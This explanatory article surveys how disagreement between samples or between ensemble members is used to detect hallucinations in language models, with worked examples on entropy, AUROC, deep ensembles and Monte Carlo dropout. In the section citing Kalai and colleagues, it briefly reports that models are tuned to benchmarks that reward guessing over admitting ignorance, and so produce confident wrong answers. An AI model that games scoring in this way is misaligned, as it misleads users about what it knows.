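# From Ensemble Disagreement to Sampling Consistency in Detecting Language Model Hallucination

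## What are hallucination, sampling and model uncertainty?

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Users often cannot spot them because people mostly ask about things they do not already know. One way to detect them is to get several answers to the same question and treat disagreement as a warning of error. With earlier neural networks, researchers got these answers from an *ensemble*, a set of models trained separately for the same task. With large language models, they usually ask one model the same question several times.

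### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. At each step, the model takes in the question and the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate rule then picks one token to add to the text. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Origins of Stochasticity* that a peaked distribution, with most of the probability on a few tokens, usually indicates low uncertainty about the next token, and a flat one indicates high uncertainty.

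The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens already in place. For a question x and an answer of N tokens:

P(answer | x) = P(token₁ | x) × P(token₂ | token₁, x) × … × P(token_N | all earlier tokens, x)

The probability of a whole answer shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. An answer of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of only about 0.35. The rest of the probability goes to other answers, many of which may mean the same thing in different words.

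The decoding method is the rule that picks the tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so in principle the same question always gets the same answer. Sampling picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, and one complete answer produced this way is a *sample*. A number called the random seed starts this process, so the same model can answer the same question differently with a new seed.

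*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug that targets KRAS G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS. KRAS G12D is another mutant. Suppose a model has written "KRAS G12" and now gives "C" a probability of 0.6 and "D" a probability of 0.4 (invented numbers). Greedy decoding prints "C" every time, while sampling prints it about six times in ten.

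Temperature controls how varied the samples are. Google Cloud's documentation describes it as the degree of randomness in token selection. In the usual implementation, a temperature T raises every token probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Values below 1 shift probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones, and sampling approaches greedy decoding as T approaches zero. For the invented sotorasib numbers, the results are as follows:

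| Setting | Probability of "C" | Chance that ten samples all agree |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 100% |
| T = 0.1 | 98% | 84% |
| T = 0.5 | 69% | 2.5% |
| T = 1 | 60% | 0.6% |
| T = 2 | 55% | 0.3% |

The model is the same in every row, so ten matching answers at a low temperature are weak evidence that its probabilities strongly favour one answer.

Very high temperatures also cause problems, because unlikely tokens are often bad ones. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) found that raising the temperature made samples more diverse but less accurate, and that a middle value of 0.5 gave the best error detection on trivia questions. Farquhar and colleagues later sampled at temperature 1 and did not find their method particularly sensitive to such details. They also excluded the least likely tokens, as many systems do. One method, top-p, keeps the most probable tokens,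 adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a set total. In Google Cloud's example, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so a top-p of 0.5 keeps A and B and excludes C.

### Hallucination and confabulation

Most uses of the word "hallucination" refer to fluent output that is false or unsupported by its source. This resembles human hallucination only loosely, since it involves no error of perception. The problem predates chatbots. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) traces it through programs that turned data tables into prose, translated text or wrote summaries, all of which could produce fluent text that their source did not support. The term has since widened to include plain factual errors, because a chatbot answering a trivia question has no source document. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language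 Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) separate factuality hallucinations, which contradict or invent facts about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the prompt, the supplied context or the model's own reasoning.

For detection, it matters more whether a wrong answer is also arbitrary. Farquhar and colleagues call answers that are both *confabulations*, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of sotorasib under identical instructions, a model sometimes answered KRAS G12C (correct) and sometimes KRAS G12D (incorrect). Even the correct answer deserves little trust here, because another seed would have produced the incorrect one.

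Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a case in which every sampled answer was wrong. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The disagreement reveals that something is wrong, but a vote among the three answers could not produce the correct date.

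Other errors, called *self-consistent errors*, are wrong answers that a model repeats in all its samples, whatever the random seed. They may come from a common misconception the model learned from its training text or from a systematic flaw in its reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish these errors from confabulations because the causes differ, and they state that their method does not help with systematically bad outputs.

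The border between the two groups is less sharp than the definitions suggest. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.97, all ten samples will give that answer about three-quarters of the time. So whether an error counts as self-consistent depends partly on the temperature and the number of samples. Samples can also disagree with each other and all be wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten independent trials, though the correct answer is 1.

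Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, give a two-part explanation of why models answer at all in such cases. First, a model learns during pretraining to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, so a date that appears only once in the text is hard to tell from a false one. By their analysis, if a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthday facts. Second, developers later optimise models for tests, most of which give one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance and sometimes scores better.

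### Entropy and the two kinds of uncertainty

Entropy puts a number on how widely a set of probabilities spreads. It is zero when one answer has all the probability, and it is largest when every answer is equally likely. The formula is

H = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

where the sum runs over the possible answers y, p(y) is the probability of each, and ln is the natural logarithm. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate it with the capital of France. If a model gives Paris a probability of 0.9 and London 0.1, the entropy is −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1), or about 0.33. An even split between the two cities would give 0.69, the maximum for two answers.

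In the example, the 0.9 probability for Paris is the sum of 0.5 for the wording "Paris" and 0.4 for "It's Paris". Counting the two wordings as different answers raises the entropy to 0.94, although the model's uncertainty about the city has not changed. *Semantic entropy* therefore groups answers by meaning before calculating entropy. Researchers estimate the entropy from samples because they can't list every answer a model might give. Nine samples of Paris and one of London again give an estimate of 0.33.

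Entropy measures the spread but doesn't identify its cause. Researchers traditionally separate two causes. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from the data or the question. For example, a request for the opening line of a story has many good answers, and more training would not reduce them to one. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from missing knowledge. Kang and colleagues give the example of a model trained mostly on English that has to handle a language with little available text, and more text in that language would help. High entropy is harmless on the story request but suggests a gap in knowledge on the sotorasib question. A formula can split total uncertainty into these two parts, but it needs a set of plausible models to compare.

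The two terms come from older kinds of machine learning and fit language models only roughly. Ou and colleagues call the split too crude for text generation. A flat distribution over the next token may reflect an ambiguous question, a gap in training or both, and the effects carry over from one token to the next. Farquhar and colleagues do not try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in their analysis. Leaving them combined does less harm for short factual questions, because a clear question with one right answer leaves little room for answers to differ harmlessly in meaning.

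### Ranking answers by uncertainty

An uncertainty score is useful if wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones, even if it does not give the exact probability that an answer is wrong. When an answer scores high, a system can decline the question, send it to a human reviewer, or run a search before answering.

The standard measure of such a ranking is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

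Take five invented questions. Ten samples for each supply the entropy, and a grader marks one main answer as right or wrong. (Farquhar and colleagues work this way: they grade a separate answer at temperature 0.1 and compute the entropy from ten samples at temperature 1.)

| Question | How the ten samples split | Entropy | Main answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 and 4 | 0.67 | wrong |
| 2 | 8 and 2 | 0.50 | right |
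| 3 | 9 and 1 | 0.33 | wrong |
| 4 | all 10 agree | 0 | right |
| 5 | all 10 agree | 0 | right |

Two wrong answers and three right ones make six pairs. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in every pair except question 3 against question 2, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If the system declines to answer question 1, its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 60% to 75%. Farquhar and colleagues also report this kind of gain, which they call *rejection accuracy*.

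If we add a sixth question on which all ten samples agree on a wrong answer, the entropy of this self-consistent error is zero, the same as for the two safest answers. With ties counting as half, the AUROC falls to 6/9, or 0.67. Calculating the entropy more carefully would not help, since the ten samples contain no disagreement to measure. Published AUROC figures usually mix confabulations and self-consistent errors in the same way, because graders mark answers only as right or wrong.

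### What an outsider can see

The scores a researcher can compute depend on their access to the model. With *white-box* access, they can run the model directly, read its internal numbers, including token probabilities, and retrain it. With *black-box* access, they see only the text of the answers. Kang and colleagues add a *gray-box* level in between, where a provider releases only some numbers, such as token probabilities.

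Outsiders now have close to black-box access to many leading commercial models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out the temperature and related sampling settings. On Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic, any temperature other than the default returns an error. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, a guide to one of the company's earlier flagship models, developers can set the temperature and read token probabilities only with the model's reasoning turned off.

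Under these limits, developers can't choose the temperature, but they can still send the same question ten times at the provider's default setting and count the answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that counts worked about as well as exact probabilities. Black-box access also allows other methods, such as asking a model to state its own confidence. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 black-box methods on four models and found that none was best in every setting.

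An ensemble requires much more computation. Kuhn and colleagues thought that using one would probably improve their results, but they sampled a single model because training several large models independently is often too expensive. The members of an ensemble have different parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training, so they may have learned different things. Ten samples from one model all use the same parameters and differ only in the random choice of tokens. If those parameters contain a mistake, it can affect every sample. It is therefore unclear whether sampling one model ten times can substitute for sampling ten models once each.

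## Why did disagreement among separately trained networks signal error?

Disagreement signaled errors in earlier neural networks because networks trained separately on the same task often made different mistakes. Most of these networks were classifiers, which choose a label from a fixed list, such as the digit in an image. Their outputs are easy to compare because two labels either match or differ.

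### Voting and independent errors

In *Neural Network Ensembles*, Hansen and Salamon (1990) tuned a classifier's design with cross-validation, which tests a network on data held back from its training. They then showed that an ensemble of similar networks could reduce the remaining error.

A majority vote among several networks can be more accurate than a single network. Suppose five networks answer a yes-or-no question, and each is independently wrong 30% of the time. The majority is wrong when at least three networks are wrong. There are ways to choose which three are wrong, ten in all, so the chance of exactly three errors is 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7², or 13.2%. Adding the chances of four errors (2.8%) and five (0.2%) brings the total to about 16%, roughly half the error rate of one network. With 21 such networks, it falls to about 2.6%. Voting only helps if the networks do better than chance.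 If each were wrong 60% of the time, the majority of five would be wrong 68% of the time.

The calculation multiplies 0.3 by itself, which assumes that the networks' errors are independent, meaning that one network is no more likely to be wrong when another is wrong. Five identical copies would always be wrong together, so their majority would be wrong 30% of the time, just like each copy.

Real networks fall somewhere in between. Suppose that 15% of the questions fool every network, and that errors on the remaining questions are independent, with each network still wrong 30% of the time overall. The majority of five is then wrong 18.5% of the time, which is not much worse than before. But adding more networks can never bring the figure below 15%, and the votes themselves now mean something different:

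| Vote | Independent errors: share of questions | Independent errors: majority wrong | Some shared errors: share of questions | Some shared errors: majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 17% | 1.4% | 47% | 32% |
| 4 to 1 | 39% | 7% | 35% | 1% |
| 3 to 2 | 44% | 30% | 18% | 18% |

With independent errors, a close vote is a warning and a unanimous vote is reassuring. With the shared errors, a unanimous vote is the least trustworthy of the three, because it includes every question that fools all the networks. So disagreement can be a good sign of error only to the extent that the networks make different mistakes. (Language models from different developers also share some errors.)

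Disagreement is a more useful sign of error when a question has many possible answers. Two networks that are both wrong on a yes-or-no question must give the same answer, but with a thousand possible labels they may well choose different wrong ones.

### Using disagreement to choose what to learn

Labelling training data often takes human work, so it is useful to label the examples that would help a network most. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed finding them through disagreement. The method trains an even number of networks on the same labelled examples, then searches for a new example that half of them label positive and half negative. Someone supplies the correct label, and the networks train again with that example included.

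Many settings of a network's parameters may fit all the labels collected so far. As in a guessing game, each new label rules out the settings that predicted the opposite. A label that rules out half of them provides one bit of information, the most that a yes-or-no answer can give. Measuring the whole set of remaining settings is usually impractical, so a committee of a few settings drawn at random stands in for it.

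Seung and colleagues analyzed a guessing game in which the task is to locate a hidden number between 0 and 1 and each reply is "higher" or "lower". Ten guesses at the midpoint narrow the range to 1/1,024 of its original size, while ten random guesses leave about 1/6 of it on average. A large committee comes close to choosing the midpoint every time. The researchers found the same pattern for a perceptron, a very simple neural network, whose error fell exponentially with the number of committee-chosen examples but only in inverse proportion to the number of random ones. In *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) showed that a committee of two is enough for the exponential fall if the information gained per query stays above some minimum.

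These were toy problems with no noise in the labels, and some setting of the parameters always fitted the truth perfectly. The committee could therefore disagree only because its networks had been trained on too little data. With real data, aleatoric uncertainty can also make predictions uncertain, as when a smudged digit could be a 1 or a 7. As the networks improved, examples that split the committee also became rarer and took longer to find.

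### Deep ensembles

Later classifiers gave a probability for every label, but they tended to be overconfident, including when they were wrong. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed a remedy that needed few changes to ordinary training:

1. Set up several networks with the same design but different random starting parameters. Five is the recommended default.
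2. Train each network separately on the whole dataset, shuffled at random. The training objective should reward probabilities that match the true frequencies, as the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label does.
3. Run every trained network on the new input.
4. Average their probabilities for each label.

For M networks, where p_m(y | x) is the probability that network m gives to label y for input x, the averaged prediction is

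p̄(y | x) = (1/M) × [p₁(y | x) + p₂(y | x) + … + p_M(y | x)]

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gave every network the same data and found that random starting weights and shuffling produced enough variety. Bagging, an older method, gives each network its own random selection from the training set, drawn with replacement. Each selection contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks usually do better with more data. Bagging made their results worse. They also tried adding slightly altered training examples chosen to increase the error, which helped on some datasets but was not essential.

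On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, one network's top choice was wrong 22.2% of the time. Averaging the predictions of five networks reduced the error rate to 19.1%, and of ten to 18.7%.

The tests on inputs for which none of the available labels was correct mattered more for error detection. The researchers trained networks on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and showed them images of letters. Any label is wrong for a letter, so a useful classifier should spread its probability widely. As the researchers added networks, the entropy of the averaged prediction rose on letters and stayed low on digits. They saw similar results when they tested networks trained on photographed digits with pictures of objects such as animals, and when they tested networks trained only on ImageNet's dogs with its other categories.

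Averaging the networks' predictions explains much of this, because it reduces overconfidence when they disagree. If one network gives a letter a 95% probability of being a 3 and another gives it a 95% probability of being an 8, the average cannot exceed 50% for either digit. The researchers also tried dropout, a substitute for an ensemble that needs less computation and randomly switches off parts of one network, but it still gave some letters a confident digit label.

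Disagreement was also a weaker signal of error on some inputs. The networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like the digit 1. Different starting parameters do little to create disagreement when the training data lead every network to the same wrong answer.

### Performance under dataset shift

Inputs can also change while the correct labels stay the same. A blurred photograph of a dog should still be labelled "dog", but a network trained on sharp images may misread it. Researchers call such differences between training and use *dataset shift*. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared ensembles with several other methods on shifted images, text and advertising data in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They applied 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths, to two of the image collections, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) and ImageNet.

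They measured whether confidence matched accuracy. Of the predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. The table gives the median error across the distorted datasets and the upper quartile, which the worst quarter of them exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
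|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| One network with rescaled confidence | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Dropout did about as well as the ensemble at the CIFAR-10 median, but the ensemble was clearly better on the harder distortions. Rescaling a single network's confidence to fit undistorted data worked well for mild distortions but much less well for strong ones. Most of the ensemble's benefit came from the first five networks.

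For the text test, Ovadia and colleagues trained an early kind of language network to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics, then tested it on posts from ten other topics. Only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on the unfamiliar topics.

Disagreement among networks made an ensemble's confidence more trustworthy than a single network's, but ensembles were not the best method in every test. A different method did best on shifted MNIST digits, and dropout did better than the ensemble on one measure when the researchers scrambled more than 60% of the categories in the advertising data. Every method became less reliable as the shift increased. In a test on bacterial DNA that mixed known and unknown classes of bacteria, the ensemble did best, but it was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was at least 90%.

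### Why random starts produce different networks

Networks with the same design and training data can disagree because they start training with different parameters. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how badly it fits the data. We can picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which each position is a setting of the parameters. Training moves a network downhill, and the landscape has many separate low regions, or basins. Networks that start in different places end up in different basins, where they fit the training data about equally well but may give different answers on new inputs.

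Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested this account on image classifiers. They compared networks trained from different random starts with snapshots of one network taken during training, and with variants made by changing a trained network's parameters. At similar accuracy, the networks from different starts disagreed on many more labels. Some variants had parameters quite far from the original network's, yet their predictions remained similar.

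The difference also appeared on unfamiliar images when Fort and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on photos of house numbers. They scored how far the predictions of five networks diverged, with zero meaning identical predictions. The score was 0.384 for independent training runs, 0.153 for snapshots from a single run, and between 0.034 and 0.155 for the variants. Shuffling the data differently also made networks diverge, but changing the random initial weights had a larger effect.

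*How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) likewise describes ensemble members as reliably reaching different basins, and notes that researchers commonly credit this for the success of ensembles. But their errors are not independent. Fort and colleagues calculated how often two networks would disagree if their predictions were unrelated apart from their accuracy, and even their separately trained networks disagreed less often than that. Real ensembles therefore lie between the two halves of the voting table.

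### Separating disagreement from shared doubt

An averaged prediction can be uncertain because each network spreads its probability across several answers, or because the networks put high probability on different answers. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) separates these two sources with a formula based on entropy. The paper applies the formula to a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible parameter settings instead of one, but it works the same way for an ensemble.

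The derivation starts with the entropy of the averaged prediction p̄:

H(p̄) = −Σ_y p̄(y) ln p̄(y)

Since p̄ is the average of the members' predictions, the first p̄(y) can be written out as that average:

H(p̄) = −(1/M) Σ_m Σ_y p_m(y) ln p̄(y)

The next step replaces ln p̄(y) with the equal expression ln p_m(y) − ln[p_m(y)/p̄(y)]. This splits the sum in two:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m Σ_y p_m(y) ln[p_m(y)/p̄(y)]

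Total entropy equals the members' average entropy plus their disagreement. The disagreement term measures the average distance between the members' predictions and the combined prediction. It is never negative, and it is zero only when all the members give identical probabilities. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues and Fort and colleagues used the same measure but summed the members' distances instead of averaging them.

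The disagreement term is also the *mutual information* between the answer and the choice of member. Suppose someone picks a member at random and draws an answer from its probabilities. The mutual information is how much, on average, learning which member was picked reduces uncertainty about the answer. Learning this doesn't reduce the uncertainty if all the members give the same probabilities, but it removes nearly all of it if each member is sure of a different answer.

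An example with three models and three possible answers, A, B and C, shows how the terms behave. A confident model assigns probability 0.98 to one answer and 0.01 to each of the others. Entropy is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Predictions of the three models | Total entropy | Average entropy of members | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give 1/3 to each answer | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
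| Each is confident of a different answer | 1.10 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Two are confident of A, one of B | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| All are confident of A | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |

The averaged prediction is one third for each answer in both of the first two rows, so its entropy doesn't distinguish them, but the individual models' predictions do. By the traditional reading, the first row shows aleatoric uncertainty, because every model gives each answer the same probability. The second shows epistemic uncertainty, because the models' predictions conflict and more data should make them converge.

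Each model in the second row also looks reliable when taken alone, because its entropy is only 0.11. In the last row, the disagreement is zero whether A is right or wrong, so the formula cannot detect an error that all the models share.

With only one model, the averaged prediction is that model's own prediction, so the disagreement term is always zero. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), which applies the same formula to language tasks, notes this for its single-model baseline. The term is zero because there are no other predictions to compare, so it is no evidence that the model knows the answer.

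Depeweg and colleagues tested whether the separation was useful for choosing new training data, the problem that query by committee had addressed. In one artificial task, noise varied by region and some regions had few examples. Disagreement was highest where examples were scarce, while total entropy did not distinguish those regions. Choosing new data by disagreement led to better predictions than choosing by total entropy on two of three artificial tasks, and to about equally good predictions on the third.

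Disagreement fully measures missing knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty, only if the ensemble's members represent the full range of models that fit the data, and five networks are a small sample of that range. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (Hoffmann and Elster, 2021) describes a deep ensemble as a crude approximation of the range, because it includes one setting of the network's weights from each region it reaches and ignores similar settings nearby. In the paper's analysis of networks that predict numbers, this can lead to a significant underestimate of epistemic uncertainty.

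The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are also less well defined than the arithmetic. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, since the same variation can count as either kind depending on the type of model and the information it receives. For example, the ambiguity in a blurry photograph appears irreducible when a network receives only that photograph, but an image from a second camera might resolve it.

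### Could one larger network do the same?

An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation to train and run as one of its members, and that computation could go into a single larger network instead. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argued in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that a larger network can provide the same benefits, and that disagreement contributes less than earlier researchers had thought.

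Abe and colleagues first tested whether unfamiliar data increases disagreement independently of the individual networks' uncertainty. They trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, then tested them on familiar and shifted images. As in earlier work, members disagreed more on the shifted images, but the individual networks were also less certain on them. When the researchers compared familiar and shifted images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, disagreement was almost the same. Any remaining difference was a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. On this evidence, disagreement rose largely because each network's own uncertainty rose.

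They then compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network that had almost identical overall performance. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single small network. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on shifted ones, where 1 would be a perfect match, so the ensemble and the wider network mostly helped on the same images.

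Abe and colleagues also found that an ensemble was about as accurate on shifted data as a single network with the same accuracy on familiar data. This held even when the ensemble combined networks of different designs. They concluded that ensembles perform better under shift because they are better classifiers in general, and that they offer no special protection against it.

One possible reply comes from the 2019 comparison. Ovadia and colleagues had already suspected that ensembles might do better simply because they were bigger, so they doubled the number of filters, the pattern detectors in an image network. The larger networks were no more accurate or better calibrated than the originals under medium and strong shift, which shows that extra size does not automatically bring the benefits of an ensemble. This does not refute Abe and colleagues, who compared ensembles with single networks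 that performed equally well, because Ovadia and colleagues did not match the two this way.

Abe and colleagues accept that ensembles outperform their individual members and that training one network to match an ensemble is not always easy. They still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, though it takes a lot of compute. Gillis and Trappenberg continue to call deep ensembles the gold standard for estimating uncertainty, but they also rate some single-network methods that need much less compute among the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

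For error detection, the result on individual uncertainty matters more than the one on network size. If networks are usually unsure on the inputs where they disagree, one network's own uncertainty provides much of the warning with a fraction of the computation, which favours checks that use a single model. But Abe and colleagues measured averages over many images, and an average can hide individual inputs on which the networks are all confident but give conflicting answers, as in the second row of the three-model table. No single network's probabilities would give a warning on such an input, so detecting the conflict would require comparing networks.

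## How was disagreement first used to detect errors in generated text?

Around 2020, researchers began to use disagreement to find errors in translations, speech transcripts and image captions. They compared the outputs of either separately trained networks or randomly altered copies of one network.

### Why text is harder to compare than labels

A program can calculate a classifier's entropy by summing over its labels, but a language model has too many possible outputs for this. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹² possible sequences of 20 tokens, and the model would have to run on each one to find its probability. Researchers therefore estimate entropy from a few outputs.

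Outputs are also harder to compare, since two translations can share few words and both be right. A longer answer also has a lower probability, even if its tokens are just as probable as those of a shorter one. The usual remedy, length normalisation, divides the logarithm of the answer's probability by the number of tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the score is −0.105 at any length.

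Researchers can also measure uncertainty one token at a time. Given the input and the text so far, choosing the next token is ordinary classification, so the formulas for classifiers apply directly. But a token-level score describes one choice in one context, while a user usually wants to know whether to trust the whole sentence.

### Ensembles that translate and transcribe

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, developed ensemble measures of uncertainty for whole sequences. They trained ten networks to translate English into German, ten to translate English into French, and six to transcribe audiobooks. The networks in each ensemble differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of their training data.

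Each ensemble generated one joint output by averaging its members' probabilities at every token. It used beam search, which repeatedly extends a handful of partial sentences by one token and keeps only the most probable. The joint translations were slightly better than a single network's, with English–German rising from 28.8 to 30.1 on BLEU, a standard 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations. In the transcripts of clean recordings, the share of wrong words fell from 5.6% to 4.2%.

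The researchers then needed a measure of how far the members disagreed about a sentence. The mutual information used for classifiers requires separate outputs from every member, which is expensive. Malinin and Gales proposed *reverse mutual information*, which measures the distance between predictions in the opposite direction, from the average p̄ to each member p_m:

RMI = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_y p̄(y) ln[p̄(y)/p_m(y)]

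When three models are each confident of a different answer, as in the earlier three-model table, mutual information is 0.99 and reverse mutual information is 1.98. Unlike mutual information, the reverse measure weights outputs by p̄, so it can be estimated using only sentences the ensemble has already written together. It is high when some members give those sentences a much lower probability than the ensemble as a whole does.

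To test error detection, Malinin and Gales replaced the outputs with correct ones, starting with the most uncertain. They scored how quickly this improved average quality, with 0 for a random order and 100 for a perfect one. The table compares total uncertainty, calculated from the probabilities of the generated tokens, with disagreement, measured by reverse mutual information.

| Finding errors | Total uncertainty | Disagreement |
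|---|---|---|
| Speech: clean book recordings | 65.9 | 61.0 |
| Speech: harder book recordings | 71.7 | 64.8 |
| Speech: meetings | 66.8 | 63.5 |
| Translation: English–German | 45.8 | 28.9 |
| Translation: English–French | 39.0 | 32.4 |

Total uncertainty was better in every row. This makes sense because a sentence can be wrong either when the members disagree or when they are all unsure. Using only the tokens in the output also helped. The English–German score fell from 45.8 to 28.1 when the researchers instead averaged the entropy over every token the ensemble could have written at each step. In a related test on the meeting recordings, length normalisation raised the score from 26.6 to 66.8.

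Translation scores are lower partly because of the grading. A recording has one correct transcript, but a good translation may be graded as an error because it shares few words with the human translation.

Disagreement was more useful for detecting unfamiliar input. The next table gives the AUROC for telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

| Detecting unfamiliar input | Total uncertainty | Disagreement |
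|---|---|---|
| Speech: harder book recordings | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Speech: meetings | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Speech: French | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| English–German translation: transcripts of books read aloud | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| English–German translation: English with the words shuffled | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| English–German translation: French sentences | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| English–German translation: German sentences | 0.35 | 0.89 |

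Total uncertainty and disagreement did about equally well on speech, but disagreement did better on translation. When the English–German ensemble received French, it often copied the French words into its output with high confidence. Total uncertainty was therefore usually lower on French than on the English the ensemble was trained to translate, and the AUROC for total uncertainty fell far below chance. The members' probabilities still differed enough for disagreement to flag the French input.

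The averages in Abe and colleagues' image tests could have hidden this case, in which the ensemble looks confident but comparing its members reveals a problem. *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties* (Fathullah, Xia and Gales, 2023) draws the same contrast between translation and images. The researchers trained five English–German networks and tested them on three kinds of unfamiliar text. Disagreement did better than total uncertainty on medical summaries (0.62 against 0.48), about the same on Reddit comments, and better on Wikipedia articles about Kyoto (0.44 against 0.30), although both Kyoto scores were worse than chance. A partial explanation is that the networks grew more confident as their output got longer, and some of the unfamiliar texts had longer sentences.

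Disagreement also fails when every member makes the same mistake. Malinin and Gales gave German sentences to the English–French ensemble, and the copying was apparently so strong that disagreement reached an AUROC of only 0.68. The AUROC fell to 0.39 when they measured disagreement on the top translation alone.

They also had each network in the ensemble write its best translation, then scored how little the wording overlapped. This score reached 0.81 on shuffled English, against 0.97 for reverse mutual information, but only 0.47 on French and 0.36 on German, both below chance. When the networks all copy the input, they produce nearly the same words, so the text doesn't show the differences that remain in their probabilities. Sampling checks that use only a model's answers have the same limitation.

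Training ten networks takes a lot of compute, so Malinin and Gales also built an ensemble from the last ten saved versions of a single training run. It detected most unfamiliar inputs nearly as well, but its AUROC was about 0.07 lower on French and German.

### Dropout as a cheaper source of disagreement

Dropout, which appeared earlier as a cheaper substitute for an image ensemble, can produce many versions of a network from one training run. During training, it randomly sets some of the network's units to zero at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally switch it off afterwards. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on and running the network several times on the same input, a method called *Monte Carlo dropout*:

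1. Take a network that was trained with dropout.
2. For each run, choose at random which units to set to zero.
3. Run the thinned network on the input and record its output.
4. Use the average of the outputs as the prediction and their spread as a measure of uncertainty.

Each random choice removes a different set of connections, so each run uses different effective weights. Gal and Ghahramani showed mathematically that training with dropout approximates learning a distribution of plausible weights, and that each run acts as a draw from it. The method requires no retraining, and the runs can happen in parallel.

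In one test, they trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air above Hawaii and asked for a prediction far outside the data. The network confidently gave an implausible value with dropout off. Its prediction was still implausible with dropout on, but it varied widely enough between runs to show that it was unreliable.

Like the variants of a single image classifier that Fort and colleagues tested, the thinned networks all come from one set of trained weights, so they can't differ from each other as much as separately trained networks can.

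In *Wat zei je?*, Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020) applied the method to a network that translated German into English. They generated one translation for each random thinning and compared every pair using BLEU, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Their uncertainty score averages (1 − BLEU)² over the pairs, so a pair with a BLEU of 0.9 counts as 0.01 and a pair with a BLEU of 0.2 counts as 0.64. They chose the translation that differed least from the others as the final output.

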